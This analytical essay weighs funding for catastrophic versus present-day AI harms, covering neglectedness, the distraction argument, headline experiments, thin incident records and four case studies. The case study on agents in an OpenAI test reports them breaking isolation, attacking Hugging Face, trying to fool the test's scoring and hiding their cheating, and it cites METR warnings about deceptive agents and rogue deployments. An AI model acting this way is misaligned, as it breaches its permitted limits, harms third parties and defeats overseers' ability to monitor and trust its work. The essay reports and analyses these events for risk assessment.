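Funders who concentrate on catastrophe can accept that the world spends far more on ordinary security and see this as a reason to fund something else. They judge a problem by its importance (how much harm solving it would prevent), its neglectedness (how little others already spend on it) and its tractability (how much progress extra effort would bring). They combine the three to estimate marginal value, the good that additional funding would do, as the table illustrates with invented numbers.

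| Invented example | Familiar problem | Neglected problem |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm per year | $50 billion | $20 billion |
| Current spending per year | $10 billion | $100 million |
| Cost of 1% more effort | $100 million | $1 million |
| Share of the harm it prevents | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Harm prevented | $50 million | $20 million |
| Harm prevented per extra dollar | $0.50 | $20 |

The neglected problem does less expected harm, but an extra dollar spent on it achieves 40 times as much because increasing the effort by 1% costs so little. A small field can therefore be right to spend nearly all its money on a problem that most people ignore, as long as others are handling the familiar one.

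The advantage of working on a neglected problem disappears if extra effort achieves too little. If 1% more effort prevented only 0.0025% of the neglected harm, both problems would return 50 cents per dollar. If it prevented none, the money would be wasted however few people worked on the problem. Neglect can even be a warning sign, because others may have seen no way to make progress or judged the danger too improbable. Richards and colleagues give the second reason to explain why governments spend little on deflecting asteroids.

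Coefficient Giving cites past results as evidence that its grants can succeed. Government institutes use tests it paid for, a training programme it supports reports that 80% of its alumni go on to work in AI safety and security, and the UK's AI Security Institute has taken up a line of research that Redwood pioneered. These are real achievements, but a funder chooses which of its successes to publish. They show that the field produces tests, researchers and ideas, but not how much any of these lowers the chance of a catastrophe.

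Coefficient Giving tells outside donors that it can typically recommend grants two to five times as cost-effective as its main funder's marginal AI safety grants. Because this compares AI safety grants only with each other, it doesn't help a donor choose between funding AI safety and funding fraud prevention.

A problem also becomes less neglected as it receives more money. In the invented example, if spending on the neglected problem rose tenfold to $1 billion and the percentages stayed the same, the return on an extra dollar would fall from $20 to $2. Coefficient Giving's commitments to AI safety have grown about sixfold in two years.

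More money may follow. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post for Coefficient Giving's AI teams, reports that dozens of philanthropists hope to deploy tens of billions of dollars in the next several years, but that too few people can find and vet projects. By its estimate, a new grantmaker would probably move more than $30 million in the first year. Coefficient Giving also names staff time as the main limit on its impact. If grantmakers are scarcer than money, a low dollar total makes the next donation look more useful than it is, at least until the field trains more of them.

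The strongest reason to expect continued neglect of catastrophic risks is that nobody profits much from preventing a catastrophe that would hurt everyone. A bank that has to refund stolen money has a direct reason to stop the theft, but an AI company would bear only a tiny part of the harm from human extinction.

But the same reasoning applies to some present harms. A bank has less reason to prevent payments to scammers when it owes no refund to the customers who authorised them. People rejected by a biased hiring system may never learn why, so they put little pressure on the company that sold it. A funder who took neglectedness seriously would consider these problems too, but an automatic filter for catastrophic risk excludes them before anyone has estimated what a grant could achieve.

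### The distraction argument

Critics of this spending often make a stronger claim, that talk of future catastrophe harms people now. Swoboda and colleagues report that the AI researcher Timnit Gebru considers such talk a diversion tactic by the same people who have put large sums into AI companies. A June 2023 editorial in *Nature*, quoted in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price, 2023), argued that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive" and that the spectre of all-powerful AI encourages investment and weakens the case for regulation. The editorial added that these narratives let a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the debate.

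Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, report that many AI ethics researchers also complain that the existential-risk community has been better organised, recruited more students and placed more sympathisers in influential jobs. They add that people on the other side sometimes deny that this imbalance in resources exists.

Vividness may add to the problem through the availability heuristic, even for a threat that nobody has experienced. In *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, a humanities scholar remarks that the wonderful stories in books on superintelligence make the subject very easy to talk about, which doesn't mean that the greatest risk lies there.

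Swoboda and colleagues turned the argument into explicit steps so that they could test each one:

1. Talk of existential risk has four effects: it increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation, helps companies steer public discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to focus legislation on AI that does not exist yet.
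2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the real harms of today's AI.
3. Therefore it distracts from those harms.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. On the first effect, they note that investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but find no evidence that talk of extinction caused this. ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation, since it could have produced both the investment and the fear. Extra investment could also pay for work on present problems. On the second effect, they point out that academics, politicians and civil society groups signed the 2023 statement on extinction alongside the executives.

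These replies weaken the suspicion that companies benefit from warnings of doom, but a critic doesn't need it. Richards and colleagues argue that time and money are limited, which would be true even if everyone who warned of extinction were sincere. They also describe a direct conflict, in which restricting the release of AI models and training data might help prevent a rogue system but could hinder rules meant to increase transparency or prevent monopolies.

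Price, a philosopher who helped found a research centre on existential risk, replies that people should take worse outcomes seriously at lower probabilities. Commercial aviation has roughly one serious accident per 10 million flights, and he suggests this as a crude upper limit on acceptable risk to humanity. He accepts that money and time are finite, but thinks this favours studying present and catastrophic risks together.

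Price's principle is a sound reply to anyone who would ignore extinction altogether. But it doesn't settle how a government should divide its budget, because a risk can be worth taking seriously even if the next million dollars would be better spent on something else.

Others deny that the two kinds of harm are separate. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the social and political damage AI already does could magnify other existential risks. If so, money spent countering disinformation might also make a catastrophe less likely. The paper proposes ways this could happen but does not estimate the size of the effect, so it can't show which kind of spending does more good.

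### Three experiments on catastrophe headlines

If the distraction argument is right about the public, people who read that AI may destroy humanity should become less concerned about the harm it does today. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments between February and June 2024. The first recruited 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans, for a total of 10,800 participants, none of whom took part twice.

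The researchers randomly assigned participants to groups. One group read five headlines, each with an opening paragraph, about AI as a threat to humanity, another read five about present harms, and a third read five about benefits. A control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone would not affect the answers.

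Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely each was within ten years, and how significant it would be if it happened. The table shows how much the catastrophe headlines changed the average rating. A dash means the article reports no result on that scale.

| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
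| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses, and with so many tests some results will look significant by chance. After they corrected for this, three effects in the table remained significant: both increases for existential harm, and the increase for immediate harm in Study 1. The last result is the opposite of distraction, because reading about extinction made people think AI was more capable of causing present harm too.

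The exception is the drop of 0.42 points in Study 2, which is less than 5% of the scale's range and narrowly missed significance after the correction. The drop did not recur in Study 3, where the published figures imply a 95% range of about −0.18 to +0.40 for the effect. The simple average of the two studies is a drop of about 0.16 points. A large distraction effect on this rating therefore looks unlikely, but a slight one remains possible. Half the participants in Study 2 were British, and each participant rated only one statement about immediate harm, whereas those in Study 3 rated all of them.

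Hoes and Gilardi also conclude that people are much more concerned about immediate risks than existential ones, but their data support a narrower claim. Participants thought immediate harms more likely and AI more capable of causing them, but rated the impact of both kinds about equally. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* observes that people can think a harm less likely without being less concerned about it, and that harms that already happen are certain to seem more likely.

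### Why the experiments can't settle the matter

Concern about two dangers can rise together even when their budgets compete, because a survey participant can give every risk the highest score while a foundation has limited money to divide. Rankings would capture some of this competition, since only one risk can come first. Hoes and Gilardi asked for rankings in the first two studies, and also asked people to sign a petition for responsible AI development, but the results they highlight come from the ratings.

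The experiments also measured people's reactions immediately after they read five headlines. Years of coverage might have a different effect, and grantmakers, legislators and students choosing a career differ from paid survey respondents. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says only that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of present ones.

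Public opinion may not be the main way that warnings about extinction would distract from present harms. CFG's *From catastrophic to concrete* argues that such warnings have failed to mobilise the public for long, and that concern about AI rises more when campaigners talk about nearer harms such as lost jobs. If so, the warnings were never likely to make the public forget present harms, but they could still change the priorities of a few large donors or ministers.

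### Grants, laws and careers

Coefficient Giving funds many causes from much the same fortune, so its records provide a partial test of whether AI safety grants crowd out its other programmes. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* reports that total giving rose by more than 50%. GiveWell, which recommends charities that help people in poverty, announced that Coefficient Giving had increased its commitment to $175 million for 2026. Giving to farm animal welfare was also growing.

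This rules out a direct swap within the largest funder, but not all crowding out. Its health programmes might have grown faster if it had not given AI safety an extra $650 million or so in a year. Malaria is also not a harm of AI, so the comparison doesn't show whether funding for catastrophic risk displaces work on AI fraud or discrimination. A better test would be to check whether foundations that already funded AI ethics research moved money to catastrophic risk after 2023.

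Concern about catastrophe may bring money to nearer problems. The OpenAI Foundation's programme on AI resilience covers the effects of AI on young people. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk, pays people who make videos and other media about AI. According to Manifund, the institute's priorities for this work include the industry's "race-to-replace" and growing harms from advanced systems, as well as loss of control. Neither organisation has published enough to show how much money each topic receives.

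On laws, one prominent critic, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, wrote that he had been "wrong about the distraction argument", both for individual opinions and for the coalitions that influence policy. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* quotes his explanation that, since President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, campaigners on safety and on ethics have often benefited from each other's work despite being unwilling to cooperate. His concession is more credible because it went against his earlier position, but it rests on his reading of events, not a count of laws.

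The post's author thinks disputes over AI ethics have instead hurt work on catastrophic risk, by making "safety" a toxic word for the US administration and many in Congress. This is also one observer's impression, but it describes a kind of crowding out that is missing from the usual argument.

At least some lawmakers have tried to keep attention on present harms. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that a UK House of Lords committee called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and warned that they must not divert policymakers from cyberattacks, child abuse material and disinformation. The committee did not rule out a catastrophe, and its warning suggests that it thought distraction was a real danger.

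Crowding out seems most plausible in careers, because a person can usually do only one job and skilled people are in short supply. Manifund reports that BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, had made 95 grants worth $5.7 million by November 2026 to people moving into full-time work on AI safety or biosecurity. Whether this takes people away from work on present harms depends on what they would otherwise have done. Coefficient Giving's $10 million for an institute to interest leading mathematicians in AI safety will mostly draw people away from mathematics, and its call for new founders especially targets staff of AI companies. A fairness researcher who switched to studying rogue AI would be a clearer loss to work on present harms, but the grant totals don't record recipients' previous work.

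## Threats with no track record: the argument for early attention and the cases that test it

Funders who concentrate on catastrophic AI are paying to prevent something that has never happened, so no incident record can show whether they are right. They can reply that past frequency is a poor guide to a new threat, because a period without incidents is statistically weak evidence of safety, and that defences take a long time to build.

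### How little an empty record proves

At 95% confidence, ten years without a disaster rule out only yearly chances above about 26%. This assumes that the chance is the same every year and that one year's outcome does not affect the next. If the yearly chance were 26%, ten quiet years in a row would still occur about 5% of the time. Statisticians commonly reject a value only if it would make a result like the observed one less than 5% likely. For *n* quiet years, the limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

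| Years without an event | Highest yearly chance the record allows |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 4 | 53% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

Four years is roughly the time since ChatGPT's release, so the absence of an AI catastrophe since then rules out very little.

These limits are not estimates, because ten quiet years are also what we would see if the chance were zero. Someone who puts the danger at 20% a year needs other evidence for that number. The calculation also assumes a constant chance, which is doubtful for AI. If more capable systems are more dangerous, the quiet years with older systems are even weaker evidence about the present. If defences improve faster than the systems do, the danger could be falling.

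The loss of the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986 shows how a clean record can mislead. NASA's managers had aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, as Price recounts, but engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman surveyed put it at about 1 in 100 launches. Before then, shuttles had flown 24 times without such a failure. That record was 79% likely if the engineers were right and almost certain if the managers were, so it did little to settle the disagreement.

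Knowledge of a particular weakness was far more useful. Engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the seals in the shuttle's booster rockets, had warned six months before the launch that the seals could fail and kill the crew. The day before the launch, they argued that it was too cold to fly. NASA officials objected, Thiokol's managers overruled the engineers, and all seven crew members died.

### When a few events cause most of the harm

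An empty or short record is especially misleading when losses are heavy-tailed, meaning that a few very large events cause much of the total harm. Losses from computer attacks follow this pattern.

Maillart and Sornette (2010), in *Heavy-Tailed Distribution of Cyber-Risks*, studied how many people's data each breach exposed. Among large breaches, the number above a given size fell roughly in proportion to that size raised to the power 0.7, so breaches ten times as large were only about five times as rare. Breaches in each tenfold size range therefore exposed about twice as many records in total as those in the range below.

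The exact shape of the tail is uncertain. In *Hype and Heavy Tails*, Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest (2016) fitted a less extreme but still heavy-tailed curve to a decade of American breaches, and found that breaches had become neither larger nor more frequent. A heavy tail means that very large losses are possible, even without an upward trend.

Financial losses can be just as concentrated. In June 2017 Russian military hackers released NotPetya, a program that spread from Ukraine to companies around the world. The White House put the damage at more than $10 billion. Breach counts would miss many of the victims because NotPetya mainly destroyed data instead of exposing it.

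Suppose an industry loses $10 million a year to ordinary attacks and also has a 1% yearly chance of a $10 billion disaster. Its expected loss is $110 million a year. About 90% of ten-year records would contain no disaster and show an average loss of $10 million a year, 11 times too low. A record with one disaster would show about $1 billion a year, nine times too high. People who rely on the last ten years will usually prepare too little, but may prepare too much just after a disaster. Experiments on learning from experience also show a tendency to underweight rare events, which adds to the usual lack of preparation.

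### Defences that take years, and successes that leave no trace

Some defences take so long to build that work has to start before the first incident. If a threat will arrive in five years and the defence takes eight, starting today leaves three years of exposure, while waiting for the first incident leaves eight.

Cryptographers face this problem with quantum computers. A powerful enough one, if anyone builds it, could break most of the digital signatures that computers now use to check that a website or message is authentic. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes a nearly decade-long standardisation effort to find replacements, which companies and governments then have to install. If this work began only after a quantum computer had forged a signature, attackers would have years to forge more before the replacements were in place.

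The case for acting early is stronger when a defence takes a long time to build or the first incident could cause irreversible harm, but a company that can block a new kind of scam within a day may reasonably wait until someone tries it.

Successful early work on a threat removes the evidence that it was necessary, much as a good email filter keeps phishing out of the breach record. Ten years without an incident could mean that the threat was exaggerated or that the preparation worked. To find out which, researchers need to know about failed attempts and near misses, or to compare places that prepared with similar places that did not.

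### Why the argument needs tests

The argument for early attention is not evidence that a particular threat is real. It would also support preparing for an alien invasion, which has no track record, could cause enormous losses, and would require defences that take decades to build. If no invasion came, the planners could claim that their defences had prevented one.

Price discusses a version of this objection called Pascal's mugging, in which anyone can demand action against anything by claiming that the possible harm is large enough. He replies that decision-makers have to rely on the expertise of the people raising a concern, and that the probabilities experts give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. His reply depends on those probabilities, which critics do not trust, and surveys of AI risk specialists may overrepresent people who were already worried.

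Tests that depend less on trust would help:

- **A mechanism:** someone can describe the steps from the present to the harm, in enough detail for others to look for the weakest one.
- **A demonstrated capability:** someone has shown under realistic conditions that the difficult steps are possible.
- **Early signs:** small, failed or harmless versions have appeared outside the laboratory.

An alien invasion fails at least the last two tests. Prompt injection met the first two in 2023, before there was much evidence that attackers were using it. The espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 was an early sign of hacking carried out largely by AI. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* tries to meet the first test for catastrophic risk by starting from effects that AI already has, such as more powerful state surveillance.

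A threat that passes all three tests could happen, but it may still do little harm. Failing the last test doesn't rule a threat out, because some disasters might happen without a small warning first. The tests are most useful for deciding which threats deserve a closer look, as four cases illustrate.

### AI agents that broke into Hugging Face

AI safety researchers had warned for years about reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in a way its developers did not intend. In May 2026, METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, gave a more specific warning in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. It had examined models that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally, and concluded that AI agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", groups of agents that run without human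 knowledge or permission. METR did not think agents could make these deployments highly resistant to security measures, but expected their ability to do so to improve substantially within months.

In its *June 2026 progress report*, METR wrote that agents facing hard tasks "routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions" to complete them or appear to have completed them. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which agents had taken extreme actions to gain long-term power.

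The following month, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test in which some tasks turned out to be impossible. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), their main aim was to learn how the test's automatic scoring worked so they could fool it. They also looked for ways to hide their cheating from a check that, as far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never put in place.

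The warnings had not led to adequate monitoring. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI's systems failed to alert the staff running the test. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI did not find evidence that its agents were responsible until 20 July, a week after the attack peaked. It later acknowledged that some early signals could have triggered a faster response.

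Other preparation did help outside investigators work out why the agents had joined the attack, because OpenAI had kept records of the agents' written reasoning. The investigators had about 1,300 of these records and more than 70,000 messages and files, which was too much to read, so they relied heavily on AI tools that METR calls "often-unreliable". OpenAI also chose the period they could examine.

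OpenAI says it has since improved its monitoring and the isolation of its test systems. It made these changes within weeks, so the time they required was not the main obstacle to making them earlier. It could have made at least some of them before July, and waiting was tolerable only because the first incident was not a catastrophe.

The case supports the warnings about losing control of AI agents. The agents acted together, outside their instructions, and tried to conceal what they had done. It is much weaker evidence of extinction risk, because they were trying to pass a test rather than gain lasting power.

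Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, goes further in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, writing that, compared with known reward hacking from six months earlier, the incident feels more than halfway to an AI takeover. Nobody can measure that distance, so the comparison only expresses her alarm. Her account of her own mistakes is more informative. When she began the investigation, she assumed that a few agents had escaped separately and wanted to steal the answers. She is a specialist in AI risk who underestimated a dramatic new threat, whereas critics expect such specialists to overestimate them, though she is only one person.

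### A weakness in HAWK

The second threat to arrive in July 2026 was AI that finds mathematical flaws in cryptography. HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, was a candidate for an American standard. It had survived two years of expert review when Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found a better attack on it. According to Anthropic, the work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000. The researcher who guided the model was not an expert in this branch of cryptography.

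The attack roughly halved HAWK's effective key length. For the smallest version, the expected work to recover a key fell from 2<sup>64</sup> steps to 2<sup>38</sup>, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remained impractical to break. But restoring the intended security would require keys twice as long, and HAWK's main advantage was its efficiency. Its designers withdrew it from the competition.

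Past performance would have been a bad guide to this threat. Anthropic reports that a year earlier, language models could not break even the most basic ciphers. The clearest warning came on 20 July, only eight days before Anthropic published the attack, when researchers released a set of 191 code-breaking tasks. Five models had each broken between six and 12 full-strength schemes in the set's harder tier, according to The Hacker News (2026).

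Preparation worked very well here, although its organisers had not designed it for AI. The US standards agency, NIST, publishes candidate schemes so that anyone can attack them before people depend on them. No one was using HAWK to protect real systems, so its failure harmed no users. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) argues that the timing was fortunate because the world is still choosing and testing replacements for current public-key cryptography.

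It is less clear how much difference AI made. In Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), the HAWK designer Leo Ducas says that three or four earlier attacks had come very close. A person reached similar results later the same week. The near misses were early signs that HAWK was fragile, and human cryptographers might well have broken it soon without AI. The case does show that a model could do such work quickly, with limited help from someone without specialist training.

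Anthropic's second result shows how a familiar name can distort attention. The model improved an attack on AES, the cipher that protects much of the world's data, but the attack works only on a weakened version with seven of the usual ten rounds of scrambling, and it is far too slow to carry out. According to *Some notes about Anthropic's new results*, most people panic when they hear of an attack on AES, but this result is much less important than the one on HAWK.

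HAWK also illustrates how breach data leave out prevented harms. An OECD monitor entry, *Anthropic's Claude AI Uncovers Cryptographic Vulnerabilities, Raising Security Concerns* (2026), records the discovery and notes that it compromised no production systems, so a database of breaches would not include it. If NIST had approved HAWK and criminals had found the flaw ten years later, the same weakness could have produced thousands of entries.

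### Deepfakes in the 2024 elections

In 2024 nearly half the world's population could vote, and many people expected AI-generated fakes to disrupt the results. In January the World Economic Forum called misinformation and disinformation the world's most severe short-term risk and said that AI was amplifying it. Věra Jourová, a vice-president of the European Commission, compared deepfakes of politicians to "an atomic bomb" that could change how people vote, according to Tech Policy Press' *The AI Election Panic*. *Don't Panic Yet* cites a large survey of AI researchers in which 86% were significantly or extremely concerned about AI and the spread of false information.

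An early sign came that same month, when up to 20,000 voters in New Hampshire received a call in which a cloned voice of President Biden discouraged them from voting. PolitiFact's *Not the AI election* reports that the audio took 20 minutes and $1 to make, and that the call stood out partly because nobody repeated it.

The disaster predicted for the 2024 elections did not happen. In January 2025 Stockwell told a British parliamentary committee, in *Written evidence from The Alan Turing Institute (RGE 11)*, that his centre had found no conclusive evidence that AI-generated falsehoods had meaningfully affected any result that year. Their volume was low compared with other kinds of misleading content, and the people who consumed deepfakes often already agreed with them. Gilbert + Tobin's *How much did AI disrupt the year of elections* quotes the centre's finding that volumes in the United States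 were "far higher – albeit still relatively moderate".

In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 recorded uses of AI in the 2024 elections. Half involved no intent to deceive. They estimated that making each of the deceptive ones without AI would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars. They also cited a project that found "cheap fakes", such as slowed-down or misleadingly cut videos, seven times as often as AI-generated content in misinformation about the American election.

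The warning about deepfakes had a demonstrated capability and an early sign behind it, so it was the mechanism that failed. *Don't Panic Yet* divides that mechanism into three steps. AI must produce more falsehoods than reliable information, the falsehoods must reach people who have little attention to spare, and they must then change minds. AI clearly made production easier, but the later steps were harder. In one experiment, about 1.7 million American voters saw an average of 754 political advertisements each over eight months, with minimal effect. Deepfakes were new, but mass persuasion had a long record of disappointing results, and researchers who knew that record were sceptical before the elections.

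Preparation may still deserve some credit. PetaPixel's *AI-Generated Images and Deepfakes Had Little Effect on 2024 Elections* (2024) reports that OpenAI blocked hundreds of thousands of requests for images of candidates in the month before the American vote. The consultant behind the Biden call faced a $6 million fine and 13 felony charges. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) found that political creators often used AI openly or to promote a candidate, partly to limit legal and reputational consequences, so the threat of punishment may have discouraged deception. But blocked users could still make simple fakes without AI, which were common, so limits on image generators were probably not what protected the elections.

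The warnings also did some damage. Stockwell describes a British candidate who received online abuse after people saw an edited profile picture and wrongly concluded that the candidate did not exist. Forecasts about election results missed real harms, such as pornographic deepfakes of female politicians.

The forecasters may have been wrong or just early, depending on why the effect was small. PetaPixel attributes it largely to images that were not yet realistic enough, in which case the effect would grow as images improve. If the main obstacle was the difficulty of persuading people, better images should change little. Linzer and Harper (2025), in *Countdown to the Midterms*, warn that the success of 2024 "should not be mistaken for stability".

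The use of AI in political advertising has grown. Before the American midterm elections of November 2026, researchers at the Wesleyan Media Project identified 220 AI-generated political advertisements worth more than $137 million, compared with $50,000 in the 2024 cycle, according to Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026). Safeguards also remained weak. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that most of the chatbots Ahmed's team tested could not recognise AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had created it themselves. The spending figures measure attention and use, but they do not show that the advertisements changed votes.

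### Decades of warnings about a cyber Pearl Harbor

In 1991 the security writer Winn Schwartau told the US Congress to expect an "electronic Pearl Harbor", a surprise computer attack on the scale of Japan's 1941 attack on the American fleet. Leon Panetta, then the US defence secretary, gave the best-known version of the warning in October 2012. He said attackers could derail trains, contaminate water supplies and shut down the power grid across large parts of the country, causing physical destruction and loss of life.

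No attack of that kind has hit the United States, though smaller versions have happened elsewhere. In December 2015 hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine for several hours. NotPetya was extremely expensive, but it was not the sudden national disaster that Panetta described. Much of the harm since then has built up over thousands of ordinary ransomware and fraud incidents, for which a security chief who had prepared only for a Pearl Harbor would not have been ready.

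It is hard to tell what preparation achieved. After Congress failed to pass a cybersecurity law in 2012, President Obama ordered NIST to develop voluntary security standards for critical infrastructure, which it published in 2014. Ukraine's operators limited the damage with a simple fallback, restoring power quickly by working their equipment by hand. Deterrence may have mattered more than either, since a government that attacked the American grid could expect retaliation.

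The threat has not gone away. In February 2024 American agencies said Chinese state-backed hackers had entered the networks of energy, water and transport organisations and were preparing for possible sabotage in a crisis. Because the original warnings set no deadline, supporters can say the attack is still to come. Critics can treat each year without one as evidence against the warnings, but the 35 such years since 1991 are still consistent with a yearly chance as high as about 8%, if that chance is constant.

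### What a fair score would need

Two of these threats arrived and two were smaller than warned, but that even split comes from choosing examples of both. If 100 warnings had led to five disasters, it would still be easy to find two of each. The selection is also skewed by publicity, because people investigate disasters and remember famous false alarms but forget most warnings that come to nothing.

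A fair test would start with a list of warnings compiled before the outcomes were known, such as every threat in a set of annual reports from one year. Each warning would need a deadline, a probability and a definition of what would count as the event. Few of the warnings above meet that standard. Jourová gave no probability for her "atomic bomb", and Panetta gave no date. Cotra came closer in August 2026, when she wrote that leading AI agents would likely be able to establish a covert, persistent rogue deployment in six months. Someone could check that claim in early 2027 after agreeing on how to test it.

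The list would also need to include harms that nobody predicted. Scoring only the warnings can reveal false alarms but not threats that everyone missed, so novelty bias would be easier to detect than familiarity bias. The harms also need to be measurable. Brookings' *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections* describes researchers who built their own archive of AI-generated campaign material. They wanted to cover lesser races because AI may have more effect there and the media had focused on national politicians.

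Most warnings about low-probability threats should not come true, even if the forecasters are good. Someone who gives 20 threats a 5% chance each should expect only one to happen. Telling a good forecaster from an alarmist therefore takes many cases. Even with 100 independent threats that each had a 5% chance, there is a 12% chance that two or fewer would happen, so a forecaster who said 5% could look too pessimistic by chance.

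Accuracy alone also doesn't show whether people paid too much attention. Price quotes the philosopher Heather Douglas, who notes that emergency rooms accept a very high rate of false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack. Suppose, with invented numbers, that preparing for each threat costs $1 million and prevents a $50 million loss if the threat arrives. Preparation pays for itself if more than one warning in 50 comes true. If it prevents only $5 million of that loss, more than one in five must come true. A fair score would therefore have to record whether each threat arrived and what people spent preparing for it, and estimate what the spending prevented.
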